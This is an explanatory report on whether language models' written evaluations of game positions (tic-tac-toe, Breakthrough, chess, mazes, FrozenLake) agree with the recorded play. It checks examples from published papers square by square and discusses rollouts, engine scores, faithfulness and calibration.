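# Do Language Models' Written Evaluations of Game Positions Match How the Games Turn Out?

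## Game positions, rollouts and written evaluations

In *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave a language model the record of a tic-tac-toe game that O had won on squares 3, 5 and 7, and asked it to evaluate O's first move in the record. The model rated O's chances as high, with a score of 0.9, but it also wrote that X had played in corner 9, which was still empty when the game ended.

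A written evaluation is a judgment of a game position in words. It usually covers who stands better, what each side threatens and what might come next, and it often ends with a number, the final score. Researchers want language models to write these evaluations for different reasons. Feng and colleagues argue that a learning program can learn from a single number how good a position is, but not why, so they train a model, which they call a language value function, to describe the position's worth in words. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, want people to be able to inspect a model's decisions through the text. They chose chess because a program can check many statements about a position.

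The tic-tac-toe evaluation named the right winner but got a square wrong, so whether it matches the game depends on which statement we check and what we check it against. Most of the terms for describing these comparisons come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by collecting rewards.

### Positions, policies and returns

A position is everything the players need to know to continue the game. In tic-tac-toe, that means the marks on the nine squares, numbered 1 to 9 from the top left, and whose turn it is. A chess position also includes castling rights and a few other details. Researchers usually give it to a language model as one line of text in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), a standard code for the placement of the pieces and the side to move.

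A policy is the rule or player that chooses the moves. Formally, it is a function π(a|s) that gives the probability of choosing move a in position s. A policy can be crude. Feng and colleagues' tic-tac-toe experiments used one opponent that moved at random and another that always took the first available square. A policy can also be a strong search program, or a language model that writes some reasoning and then names a move. A two-player game needs a policy for each side, and the two can differ.

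A rollout is a simulated continuation of a game from a given position under given policies. It usually runs to the end of the game, though some experimenters stop it after a few moves and evaluate the position reached. Backgammon players did rollouts by hand before they used computers, playing the same position many times with different dice and counting the wins. The return is the result of one rollout as a number. In this report, it is 1 if a named side wins, 0 if the game is a draw and -1 if that side loses. O won the game with the phantom mark in corner 9, so the return for O was 1.

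One return says little about a position, because the same position can lead to a win today and a loss tomorrow. The value of a position under a policy is the average return over all the ways the game could go, each weighted by its probability when that policy plays on:

Vπ(s) = E[G | position s, policy π]

Here G is the return and E is the expected value, or long-run average. Feng and colleagues give the more general textbook form, which sums the rewards at every step and shrinks later ones by a discount factor. A board game scored only at the end has a single reward, so without discounting the sum equals the game's result.

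Nobody can usually compute that average exactly, so researchers estimate it. They play K rollouts from the position and take the mean:

Vπ(s) ≈ (G1 + G2 + ... + GK) / K

Five rollouts with three wins, a draw and a loss give an estimate of (3 + 0 - 1)/5 = 0.4. Feng and colleagues used five rollouts for each position and move in tic-tac-toe. The estimate varies from one batch of rollouts to the next, and it varies more with smaller batches.

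The policy used to play out the games matters as much as the number of games. Backgammon analysts know that if a program plays one type of position badly, its rollouts will understate the chances of whichever side has to play that type of position. Running more rollouts doesn't correct this, because it brings the average closer to the position's value under that program's play, including its mistakes.

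### Three references for one judgment

Tic-tac-toe is small enough that the results of random play can be computed exactly. *TICTACTOEPROBLEM*, a computer notebook on the Williams College website, goes through all 362,880 orders in which the players could fill the nine squares and stops each game at the first completed line. If both sides choose uniformly among the free squares, starting from an empty board, the first player wins 737/1260 of the games (about 58.5%), loses 121/420 (28.8%) and draws 8/63 (12.7%). The value for the first player under random play is therefore 0.585 - 0.288, or about +0.30.

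The NSA's *May 2018 Puzzle Periodical* (2018) gives a short proof of the figure for draws. In a drawn game the second player ends with four marks, and every row, column and diagonal must contain one or two of them. Sixteen arrangements of the four marks meet that condition. The players can reach each arrangement in 5! × 4! = 2,880 orders, so 46,080 of the 362,880 possible orders, or 8/63, end in a draw.

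Percentages taken from a count of distinct tic-tac-toe games can look like win rates, but they ignore how the players choose their moves. In *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe*, Juul counts 255,168 distinct games, of which the first player wins 131,184, loses 77,904 and draws 46,080. Draws are therefore 18% of the distinct games, compared with 12.7% of games under random play, where players choose evenly among the free squares. Both figures are correct, but the count weights every distinct game equally, whereas random players are more likely to play any particular short game than any particular long one. A particular five-move game has a probability of 1 in 15,120, which is 24 times the 1 in 362,880 probability of a particular nine-move game. Every draw lasts nine moves, so draws make up a larger share of the distinct games than of the games that random players actually play.

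Juul adds that the game ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake, so its value under best play is 0. The sentence "the first player is better" is therefore true under random play but false under perfect play. Someone would want the +0.30 estimate before playing a careless opponent and the 0 before playing a competent one. A model that has not been told which value to estimate can reasonably give either.

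When a model has seen rollouts, some of its statements are only about those games, such as who won, on which squares, and after how many moves. Random play in general and perfect play are both irrelevant to such statements. In the example from Feng and colleagues, the instructions made this explicit by telling the model to rely only on the playing history and not to evaluate the game with its own judgment. According to that history, the claim that there was an X in corner 9 is false.

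The score can be compared with each reference in the same example. After O moved to square 3, O held squares 1, 3 and 5, X held 2 and 8, and it was X's turn with four squares free.

- **The rollout shown.** O won, so the return was 1.
- **The value under random play.** O completes a line by taking 7 or 9, and X completes one only by taking both. Of the 24 orders in which random players could fill the last four squares, O wins 20 and X wins 4, which gives O a value of about 0.67.
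- **The value under best play.** X can block 7 or 9 but not both, so O wins by force and the value is 1.

The model's 0.9 is close to the return shown and to the value under best play, but clearly too high for random play. The main tic-tac-toe experiment set a language model against a random opponent, so the value under those policies was different, probably between 0.67 and 1. The invented mark in corner 9 doesn't affect any of these comparisons, so the words and the number need to be checked separately for errors.

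### Four properties of an evaluation

Agreement with the record means that statements about the rollouts shown are true of those rollouts. The phantom mark violates this property. Accuracy is how close the judgment comes to a chosen reference value. Internal consistency means that the analysis, the numbers and the chosen move fit one another. Faithfulness means that the written reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

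These can easily differ. In an invented example, two random players play two games from the empty board, with X moving first, and O wins both, which should happen in about one in twelve such pairs. Four models are given the record, and each writes an evaluation with a score from X's side. Accuracy is measured against the value under random play, +0.30.

| Evaluation | Agreement with the record | Accuracy of the score | Internal consistency |
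|---|---|---|---|
| A: "O won both games. X still has the better chances, because X moves first. Score +0.3." | holds | holds | holds |
| B: "X won both games, so X has the better chances. Score +0.3." | fails | holds | holds |
| C: "O won both games, so O has the better chances. Score -1." | holds | fails | holds |
| D: "O won both games and has the better chances. Score +0.3." | holds | holds | fails |

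Evaluation A is a good judgment followed by an unlucky result. The two defeats are little or no evidence against it, because the first player stands better under random play but still loses nearly three games in ten. Evaluation C fits the record exactly but concludes far too much from two games. If the reference had been the average of the rollouts shown, which is -1, C would have been exactly right and A wrong by 1.3. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which reference was used.

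The table has no column for faithfulness because the four texts don't contain the information needed to judge it. Suppose A's model copied its +0.3 from an example in its instructions and would have printed the same number after any pair of games. Its text would still be true, accurate and consistent, but the stated reason, that X moves first, would have played no part in producing the score. If C's model did arrive at -1 by counting the two defeats, its explanation would be faithful even though its answer is poor.

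In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the way a system reached its decision, from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. Their example is a system with a separate component that learns from human-written explanations to produce a text for each decision. The component can learn to write very convincing explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to how the system made the decision. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, because it encourages people to trust it without good reason.

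Faithfulness is harder to test than the other properties because a program can't look up a model's reasons the way it can check whether square 9 was empty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes current methods as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. The distinctions between these properties are now fairly standard in chess research. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) sorted 84 groups of chess studies published since 2023, with separate categories for the correctness or usefulness of an explanation, the faithfulness of the reasoning, and calibration, which is whether positions given a stated win probability are won that often. They did not count a strong move as evidence of planning unless a study had examined the planning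 itself.

### Engines, centipawns and win rates

Unlike tic-tac-toe, chess has far too many positions to analyze exhaustively, so researchers use an engine, a conventional game program, as their reference. They usually choose Stockfish, which is free and much stronger than any human player. Its basic method is minimax search. The program tries each legal move, each reply and so on, gives the position at the end of each sequence of moves, or line, an estimated numerical score, and works backwards, assuming that White always picks the move leading to the highest score and Black the move leading to the lowest. Search depth is measured in half-moves, where a half-move is a move by one side. The principal variation (PV) is the line in which both sides play the engine's preferred moves.

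An engine's score is an estimate, not a proven value under best play. According to Stockfish's *FAQ*, a full search would stall at a depth of perhaps 8 to 10, so the program discards most branches early and follows a few much further. At a depth of 50, Stockfish 15.1 considers on average about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves usually available at each half-move. As a result, it sometimes misses a short checkmate that a search without pruning would have found. Endings with few pieces are an exception, because complete tables of their results exist. When Stockfish finds a forced route into an ending that the tables show is won, it reports a score close to 200 pawns to mark a certain win.

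Engines traditionally report their estimates in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 once meant an advantage worth about one extra pawn. In current versions of Stockfish, the score is much less closely tied to material. The developers have rescaled it so that +100 corresponds to a 50% probability of winning when Stockfish plays itself with about a minute on each clock.

Few readers can make much of centipawns, and Lichess' *Accuracy metric* sets out the conversion that the chess website Lichess uses to turn them into a percentage:

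win rate = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(-0.00368208 × cp)) - 1)

Here cp is the score in centipawns. For cp = 100, the exponent is -0.368, e to that power is about 0.692, and 2/1.692 is about 1.182. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.182, multiplying by 50 gives 9.1, and adding 50 gives a win rate of about 59%. The part in the outer brackets runs from -1 to 1, the same range as the return, so a 100-centipawn advantage is about +0.18 on that scale.

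The curve is used because it is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A player who loses 300 centipawns from a level position falls from 50% to about 25%. With a lead of 1,000, the same loss means a fall from about 97.5% to 93%, and the player will probably still win.

Lichess gives 59% for an advantage that wins 50% of the time on Stockfish's own scale. Lichess based the shape of its curve on real games, with players rated 2300 as the benchmark, so its percentage is close to a value under a strong human policy. Stockfish's scale comes from engine games, where draws are far more common. A score of 0 gives 50% on Lichess, but Stockfish playing itself from such a position draws almost every time. The Lichess percentage therefore makes better sense as an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, than as a frequency of wins. When a language model writes "White wins 59% of the time",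 it doesn't specify which population of games the percentage describes.

Kim and colleagues use the Lichess formula to compute the reference win rates in their experiments, and they measure two of the properties above separately. They measure accuracy as the average absolute difference between the win rates a model assigns to its candidate moves and the engine's win rates for those moves. They measure internal consistency as how often the model's final move is the candidate to which it assigned the highest win rate. If a model assigned win rates of 40% and 30% to two moves that the engine rated at 80% and 70%, and then chose the first, it would score badly on accuracy but perfectly on consistency.

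### Reasoning text and the training behind it

In most of these experiments, the model writes its analysis, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives a move or a score. Language models produce text one piece at a time, and each piece can depend on everything already written, so an analysis written before the answer can influence it, while an explanation added afterward cannot. Writing the analysis first does not guarantee this influence, because the model may choose a move early and then write an analysis to fit it.

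Researchers cannot always see a model's full reasoning trace. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) describes a tournament in which 27 language models played four-in-a-row, a board game related to Connect Four. The makers of the proprietary models return only summaries that omit the intermediate reasoning steps, so the analysis of how models plan covers only the 14 whose full traces were available, with 9,696 traces from 1,092 games. The same limitation applies to any claim about the written reasoning of the best-known commercial models.

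Kim and colleagues print a sample of the trace they want a model to write for chess. It gives the position and the side to move, then a candidate move in which the rook captures a pawn on f4. For that move, it lists a likely continuation, an advantage for Black of about 3.20 pawns, and a win rate for Black of 87.03%. The other candidates follow, and then the best move. Each of these claims appears in a predictable place, so a short program can extract it and check it against the rules of chess or the engine's analysis.

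The sample also contains an error that such a comparison can reveal. It pairs a lead of 320 centipawns with a win rate of 87%, but under the Lichess formula 320 centipawns correspond to about 76.5%, and a win rate of 87% would require a lead of about 517. The mismatch matters little here, because the sample is meant to illustrate a format and has several lines cut. Still, a reader with no chess knowledge could have found it with a calculator.

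Models learn to write such traces through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example texts so that the model produces similar ones. Kim and colleagues used a program to generate their example traces from 10,000 positions with stored Stockfish analyses, mainly to teach the format. Outcome-only training is reinforcement learning that rewards the final answer and ignores the reasoning before it. In their chess experiments, the reward combined a small neural network's estimate of the winning chances after the chosen move with a reward for following the required output format. Neither part depended on whether the captures, continuations and win rates in the trace were correct.

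## Evaluations written after the play has been shown

A model that is shown how a game continued should have an easier task than one shown only the board, because it can report events instead of predicting them. Feng and colleagues built a training method on this idea in a paper first posted in November 2024 and revised in 2025. They also printed many of their models' evaluations in full, with the boards and moves, so anyone can check each statement.

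### How rollouts become a written value

Feng and colleagues object that averaging the returns of the rollouts discards everything about how the games went, including the moves that decided them. Their language value function keeps a description instead:

V(s) = D(possible continuations from s under policy π)

Here D is any procedure that turns the continuations into text. In practice, D is a language model with suitable instructions.

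One version of the method, language Monte Carlo, works from complete rollouts. A model reads K finished games from the position and summarizes them:

V(s) ≈ G1(rollout 1, ..., rollout K)

G1 is the summarizing model, and it takes the place of the mean in the ordinary formula.

The other version, language temporal difference, needs only a few moves of play. It imitates a standard shortcut in reinforcement learning, which estimates a position's value from the rewards over the next few moves plus the estimated value of the position they lead to. The program simulates K short continuations, and a model evaluates the last position of each. A model with a second set of instructions, G2, merges each evaluation with a description of the moves that led there, and G1 summarizes the results:

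V(s) ≈ G1(G2(moves 1, V(s1)), ..., G2(moves K, V(sK)))

The evaluations of the later positions may be poor at first. But some continuations reach the end of the game, where the result is certain, and repeated rounds of training can carry that information back to earlier positions.

A smaller model, the language value function, then learns to write similar evaluations by supervised fine-tuning on the summaries. A conventional value function instead learns to reduce the gap between its number and the returns. The average of 1, 1 and -1 is always 1/3, but a language model that summarizes three games can describe something that happened in none of them. The published algorithms have no step that compares the summary with the games, so the smaller model learns from any such mistake. Feng and colleagues present G1 and G2 as analogies to averaging and addition and leave a theoretical foundation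 to future work.

### Tic-tac-toe: a good score with false reasons

The tic-tac-toe instructions restrict the model to the playing history and require "Win probability, Threat, and Potential strategies", followed by a final score. A score of 1 means O has the advantage, -1 means X has it, and 0 means a draw. The instructions don't define fractional scores, but the worked example after them ends with a score of -0.9.

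That example starts from this board, with O to move:

```
O | O | X
4 | X | 6
7 | 8 | 9
```

O plays 4, then X plays 7 and wins along 3, 5 and 7. The sample answer is right to favor X and to suggest that O should have taken 7. But it is wrong that O "was able to occupy 1, 4, 7", because X had just won the game on square 7. Elsewhere in their appendix, Feng and colleagues print a slightly different version, in which O "can occupy" those squares, which was true until X moved, and the score is -0.8. The model's prompt therefore contained a false statement about the board just before the model wrote its own evaluation. Nobody tested whether correcting the example would have reduced the errors.

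The evaluation with the phantom mark in corner 9 followed this example. The position before O's move was:

```
O | X | 3
4 | O | 6
7 | X | 9
```

O played 3, X played 4, and O won with 7. The main statements in the evaluation compare with the game as follows.

| Statement | Check against the game |
|---|---|
| O can win by playing 7. | True. O could also have won with 9. |
| X has played 9. | False. Square 9 was empty at the end. |
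| X failed to block the winning line. | True. X played 4. |
| X could have occupied 4, 6 and 9 to block the line. | False. X did take 4, and none of these squares is on the line 3-5-7. |
| The final score is 0.9. | Close to the return of 1. |

O won because it threatened both 7 and 9 at once. The model's evaluation omits this double threat and says X missed a defense, but X had none. A player who learned from this text would value the right move but might expect a more careful opponent to survive it. The wording may come from the worked example, which has a similar sentence about squares that X "could have occupied".

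False reasons matter more when another model has to use them to choose a move. At the start of training, Feng and colleagues gave a model the same board with written evaluations of moves 3, 7, 4 and 9, and asked it to choose one. All four evaluations ended with a score of 0.9. The model chose 7, although 9 wins at once by completing the diagonal 1-5-9.

An analysis of the four moves shows that this choice did not put the win at risk. The last column gives the number of orders in which two players moving at random could fill the remaining four squares.

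| O's move | Squares that then complete a line for O | O's wins under random play |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7, 9 | 20 of 24 |
| 4 | 6, 7, 9 | 22 of 24 |
| 7 | 3, 4, 9 | 24 of 24 |
| 9 | None needed | Already won |

X has no immediate win after any of these moves and can block only one square, so all four win by force. The remaining free square, 6, also wins because it threatens both 4 and 9. Move 7 is as safe as move 9 even under random play. After move 7, O will fill two of the four remaining squares. Three of those four complete a line for O, so O must complete one, and X cannot complete a line first. The model's choice delayed the win by one O move.

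The explanation for the choice is still wrong. The evaluation of move 9 said that O would play there to create "a potential winning opportunity" and then win with 3 or 7. It also put an X on square 3. Both statements are false, because move 9 ends the game and X holds only 2 and 8. The instructions told the choosing model to use the evaluations and ignore its own knowledge of the game. The model repeated the error about move 9 and preferred 7, partly because O could "then play 9 to win the game". The equal scores and the false description hid the fact that 9 wins immediately and 7 does not.

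### Two comparisons that do not isolate the training

Feng and colleagues contrast the evaluation of move 3 with a better one, labeled "After", in which the model correctly wrote that O won immediately in every rollout, that X never threatened anything, and that the score was 1. But this second evaluation was of move 9, and the model received five rollouts instead of one. The five rollouts were identical because each ended with O's first move. Copying such a record correctly is much easier than explaining a double threat, so the comparison is not a controlled test of the method. Even for a less trivial move, five rollouts would give only a rough estimate of the chances.

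The comparison of move choices has a similar problem. At the start of training the model chose among four moves, but at the end the list contained only move 9, the winning move. The system asks the policy for a move ten times and keeps up to ten different candidates, so the single entry suggests that the trained policy proposed the winning move every time, which is some evidence of progress. But because the model had only one move to choose from, the comparison gives no evidence about whether it had become better at weighing evaluations.

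### Breakthrough: sentences from the wrong board

Breakthrough is a less familiar game, and language models' training data probably contains little about it. In the 5x5 version, each side starts with ten pieces on its two nearest rows. A piece moves one square forward, straight or diagonally, but captures only diagonally. A player wins by reaching the far row or capturing every opposing piece.

Feng and colleagues print an evaluation of the following position, with White to move up the board:

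```
5  b b . b .
4  b . . b .
3  . . b w .
2  w . w . .
1  w w w w w
   a b c d e
```

The model received two continuations of four half-moves each, with a written evaluation of the position after each one. In the first continuation, White moves to e4 and b3 and loses both pieces without capturing anything, so White's lead of eight pieces to six disappears. In the second, White captures one piece and leads by eight to five. Neither continuation finishes the game.

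The summary nevertheless states that the two continuations show "a clear path to victory for White". This is reasonable for the second, where White can move a piece from d3 to d4, where no black piece can capture it, and then to c5 or e5. Black's most advanced piece needs two moves to reach White's home row, so it arrives too late. The first continuation has no comparable path, and the summary does not mention White's two lost pieces. The same paragraph also describes White's advantage as slight.

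Several of the summary's mistakes can be traced to the continuations. Its first recommendation, d3 to d4, is illegal on the board under evaluation because a black piece is on d4. The move comes from the evaluation of the last position in the second continuation, where d4 is empty. The summary also mentions a black piece on e4, which is there only at the end of the first continuation. Its other recommendation, e1 to d2, is said to capture a "potential piece", but d2 is empty. That phrase comes from the first continuation's evaluation, where d2 is also empty.

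Even the sentence about two variations is copied word for word from the evaluation of the second continuation's last position. According to the printed instructions, a model writing such an evaluation is given only a board, so it had no two variations to describe. The summarizing model then repeated the sentence where two variations did exist. Most of these errors attach a statement, true or false, to the wrong board, and a model shown more play has more boards to mix up.

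A second printed example allows a fairer comparison, because the untrained and trained versions of the same small model evaluate the same board. White is to move:

```
5  . . b . b
4  . b b . .
3  . w . . .
2  . w . . .
1  w w . . w
   a b c d e
```

The untrained model favored Black and recommended moving from b2 to b3, a square that White already occupies. The trained model was right to favor White and to recommend capturing on c4 from b3. Black could recapture only from b5 or d5, and both squares are empty, so White reaches one of them on the next turn and wins. The trained model's other suggestion, b2 to c3, also wins, but takes a turn longer if Black replies by capturing on b3.

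The trained model again cites evidence that does not exist. It supports the capture with a "key variation" and "the look-ahead variations", but the evaluation instructions that Feng and colleagues print for Breakthrough contain the rules and the board, with no variations. The training method explains why the model would invent them, since it learned to imitate summaries that discussed variations but had to write its own without seeing any. Its conclusion is still correct, and a few moves of analysis confirm it.

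### Mazes and ice

The model had simpler facts to report in the maze experiments. In one example, the agent stood at (5, 7) with walls above and below it, and the goal was at (8, 6). The instructions asked for an evaluation of "move down", but the model evaluated "move up". It gave the distance to the goal as 6, although its first sentence correctly placed the goal three rows down and one column to the left, a distance of 4. Six is the correct distance from (5, 9), a square that the model mentions as a stop in the continuations, so this may be another case of a statement attached to the wrong position. The model also listed down as possible and right as blocked, when down was blocked and right was open.

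Look-ahead corrected an important error in another pair of maze evaluations. Without it, the model wrote that there was no wall below the agent and that moving down would bring it closer to the goal. With look-ahead, the model correctly wrote that moving down would leave the agent where it was. It then miscounted several distances and described the same square as one step from the goal in one sentence and two steps in another.

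Feng and colleagues also trained models on FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses a slippery grid to a goal without falling into a hole. The instructions define the score as minus one-tenth of the distance to the goal after the move, with special scores for reaching the goal or falling into a hole. One example from the end of training used this grid, where P is the player, G the goal and H a hole:

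```
_ _ G _
_ _ _ H
_ H _ _
P _ H _
```

The player is five steps from the goal. A successful move up or right leaves four steps and should score -0.4, while a move left runs into the edge and should score -0.5. The written evaluations gave -0.5 for up and right and -0.4 for left, so the one move that made no progress had the best score. The model that chose the move identified left as the best-scoring option but chose up because this would bring the player closer to the goal, despite its instruction to rely on the evaluations. Its analysis also placed the goal and the player in the wrong parts of the grid.

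### What the method achieved overall

The aggregate results are much better than the reasons printed in these examples. For Breakthrough, Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and used the 70-billion-parameter version to write the summaries. Monte Carlo tree search chose the moves by simulating many games, so the evaluations describe a position's value under a strong policy.

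The researchers tested whether models could say which side was better in 3,000 positions. They determined the correct answers by simulating games to the end from each position and picking the side whose win rate exceeded a set threshold. The best model that relied on instructions alone was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained model exceeded 85%. The researchers counted only answers from which a program could extract a verdict, so evaluations without a clear verdict did not lower the score.

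The small model therefore did much better than the larger model that had written its training texts. The improvement must have come from the simulated play, since the larger model knew little about the game. Accuracy on new positions also rose as the training set grew from about 400 to 45,000 positions. Looking ahead eight moves instead of four improved the results on the training positions but slightly worsened them on new ones. None of these figures measures whether the threats and variations in the text were real.

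In the mazes, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini without further training. They tested 30 starting positions with three runs each. The rewards are negative, and higher numbers are better.

| Method | Double T maze | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses a move directly | -27.29 ± 4.43 | -27.05 ± 5.27 |
| Written evaluations without look-ahead | -18.33 ± 6.11 | -33.57 ± 14.41 |
| One continuation of three steps | -17.85 ± 3.68 | -20.85 ± 7.59 |
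| Four continuations of one step | -17.48 ± 4.53 | -12.65 ± 4.72 |
| Eight continuations of three steps | -11.19 ± 2.86 | -12.23 ± 4.49 |

Evaluations without look-ahead helped in one maze and, if anything, hurt in the other. Evaluations based on simulated steps helped in both, even though a random policy chose the steps. The experiment does not show how much of this benefit came from the written evaluations and how much from the simulations, because it has no condition in which the system averages numerical scores from the same simulations.

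The researchers report that the system's win rate in tic-tac-toe against a random opponent rose from about 40% to 90%. For comparison, a player who also moves at random wins 58.5% of games when moving first and 28.8% when moving second. The trained system also beat a version of the 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses numerical rewards.

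Feng and colleagues report that the language value function "can easily hallucinate" when it evaluates a position and move that it has not seen in training, and that such evaluations made the policy worse. They therefore restricted the choice to moves that the current policy had proposed, which are more likely to resemble the training data. This limits the harm to the policy but does not improve the evaluations of unfamiliar moves. They also found that the model quickly forgot positions from earlier rounds, so they trained it on the data from the last three rounds together.

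All the language models in these experiments date from 2024, so their difficulty in keeping track of nine squares is a poor guide to how often a current model would make the same mistakes. The training problem depends less on the models' age, because a model trained to imitate summaries of play will learn to refer to play even when it has seen none.

### Predicting the play before judging it

Showing a model several complete rollouts for every move takes a lot of computation when games are long. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead train a model to predict the play. An actor-critic method has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which evaluates them. Here the critic first writes a short account of what will probably happen after a move, then states whether the move was the best available and, if not, how to improve it. The actor uses this criticism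 to revise its move and is then trained to choose the revised move directly.

The critic learns from single steps of real play. After the actor moves and the environment responds, the model predicts how play will continue. It then combines the observed response with this new prediction to form the training target for its original prediction. The method resembles language temporal difference, but the critic does not need a batch of simulated continuations to evaluate a move.

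One test was the game of 20 Questions, in which the model had to identify a hidden object. In a printed example the object was a raisin, and the model had established that it was a fruit, not red, and common in salads. The model was about to ask whether the object was green. The critic predicted that it would go through the colors one by one, and objected that asking about taste or size might be more informative. The model then asked whether the object was common in fruit salads. The advice seems sensible, but the prediction behind it can't be compared with the game, because the model changed its question and so the predicted play never happened.

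The researchers compared the method with their own implementation of natural language reinforcement learning and with two numerical methods, PPO and GRPO. They trained two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger QwQ-32B. The table gives the percentage of games won in 20 Questions and the average score, from 0 to 1, on simulated retail customer service.

| Method | 20 Questions, 7B | 20 Questions, 32B | Retail, 7B | Retail, 32B |
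|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.2 | 24.0 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 18.4 | 25.6 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Natural language reinforcement learning | 25.8 | 31.8 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic | 26.0 | 32.1 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

In 20 Questions, both methods with written evaluations clearly beat the numerical ones, but they differ from each other by only 0.2 percentage points, which is one game with 500 test objects. Learned predictions do better in the customer service task, where the conversations are longer and more complicated. The older method also needed five times as many rollouts for each training step.

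Hong and colleagues then tested whether the critic's judgments matched the results. A separate language model read each critique and converted it into a probability of success. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in the observed returns these probabilities explained:

explained variance = 1 - Var(return - prediction) / Var(return)

Always predicting the average scores 0, and predicting perfectly scores 1. On 100 new customer service conversations, the trained critic scored 0.33 for retail requests and 0.26 for airline requests, a category absent from its training. The untrained critic scored 0.18 and 0.14. A numerical critic trained on the same retail conversations scored higher than both, at 0.41 and 0.28. Training therefore made the written judgments more accurate, but they still predicted the outcome less well than the numerical critic did. The researchers reply that the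 text is meant to explain to the actor how to improve its moves, and that a score alone does not include that explanation. Their results support this, although better moves do not show that the explanations are true.

Hong and colleagues also offer a proof that, after ideal training, the written evaluations rank moves in the same order as the true values. The proof assumes that combining two descriptions in words has the same effect inside the model as adding their numerical representations, with less weight on the later one. They concede that such assumptions are difficult to guarantee in practice. In the examples from Breakthrough, a model combined descriptions and mixed up their boards, which is a reason to doubt that the assumptions hold for real summaries.

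Their training procedure does address the imaginary variations. When a reasoning model writes a training target, its chain of thought may mention the observed response or the final score, which the critic will not have when it judges a new move. The researchers therefore ask the model to rewrite its reasoning so that it appears to infer these facts. For example, a statement that the final score is 0 should become a prediction that the attempt will fail.

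This removes references to evidence that the critic lacks, but it makes the reasoning unfaithful. The model knew what happened next when it reached the target judgment, and the rewritten text presents that judgment as a conclusion from earlier information, which may not have been enough to support it. The critic then learns to imitate confident reasoning that did not produce the judgments in its training data.

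### Later uses of recorded play

Several systems from 2026 still look ahead but return to numbers for the final judgment. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), one model predicts the next observation in a text-based household game, and a separate critic estimates the probability of success from there. This separation makes errors easier to locate because, if the agent takes the proposed action, a researcher can compare the predicted observation with the real one without interpreting a paragraph that mixes prediction and judgment.

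*ProAct* (2026) describes a system that averages the returns of many rollouts instead of using a written summary. A language model with 4 billion parameters needed three to six seconds to choose one move, so the researchers had a random policy play the rollouts. In the number puzzle 2048, this policy completed more than 1,000 rollouts in under three seconds. The average over so many games varies little, but it estimates the position's value under random play, which can differ greatly from its value when the language model continues the game.

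*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) provides further evidence that a record of other attempts improves a judgment. It reports large gains in accuracy when a value function can read other answers to the same prompt along with their rewards. These answers provide information about both the reward and the policy's usual behavior. The evaluations are again numerical and concern text generation instead of board games, so the result supports using rollouts but doesn't show that written reasons are true.

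Judging moves after the game can make every move by the loser look like a mistake. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) addresses this by changing what the written analysis must cover. A model reads the whole finished game once and writes whether each move was sound when the player made it and how it affected the result. A sound move from a lost game can therefore still serve as a good example. This method separates two judgments that a single final score combines, but it still relies on the model to recognize a sound move.

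Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMO*, had models draw general lessons from finished games and add them to the instructions for later ones. When a new lesson contradicts an old one, the system deletes both without replaying the games to check which is right. This avoids conflicting advice but can discard a true lesson along with a false one. Across five games, including negotiation and simplified poker, the average win rate of GPT-4o mini rose from 25.1% to 49.5%. Reinforcement learning remained more effective in games where both players can see everything. Tic-tac-toe and Breakthrough are also games of this kind.

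Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) test most directly whether models understand recorded play, in *BenchTrace*. They collected 1,821 records of agents attempting six kinds of task, including text adventure games. Two AI models annotated the important failures, and a human expert settled their disagreements. The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B whether each attempt had gone wrong, where, and why.

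Both models answered the first question correctly about 94% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had selected most of the records for their failures. When told where the mistake was and asked only to name its type, GPT-4.1 was right in 56% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 45%. In the text adventures, both models recognized every unsuccessful game but named the type of mistake correctly only 44% and 40% of the time. The models were correct at all three stages for fewer than 30% of the records.

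Huang and colleagues also tested whether agents avoided a mistake after reflecting on an earlier example of it. Only a fully correct reflection was strongly associated with avoiding the mistake. Agents that knew they had lost but misidentified the reason gained much less from the record.

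## Stated win probabilities and measured outcomes

Feng and colleagues asked their model for a score between -1 and 1, but most people find a chance of winning easier to read. If draws are impossible, a score of s corresponds to a win probability of (1 + s)/2, so the model's score of 0.9 for O's move to square 3 would mean a 95% chance of winning. If draws are possible, the same score can correspond to different win probabilities. For example, the average return is also 0.9 if O wins 90% of the games and draws the other 10%.

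Either way, testing the number takes enough rollouts and a suitable measure of the error.

### How many rollouts a probability needs

Feng and colleagues used batches of five rollouts in tic-tac-toe. If a player wins all five rollouts from a position, the average return is 1, the highest possible. But a player whose true chance of winning under the rollout policy is only 55% will still win all five about one time in twenty, because 0.55 to the fifth power is about 0.05. Five wins therefore aren't enough to distinguish a slight advantage from a certain win.

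If there are no draws and the rollouts are independent, the share of wins in n rollouts has a standard error, or typical distance from the true probability p, of

√(p(1 - p)/n)

About 95% of large batches give a share within 1.96 standard errors of p. For the estimate to fall within a margin m that often, the number of rollouts must be about

n = 1.96² × p(1 - p)/m²

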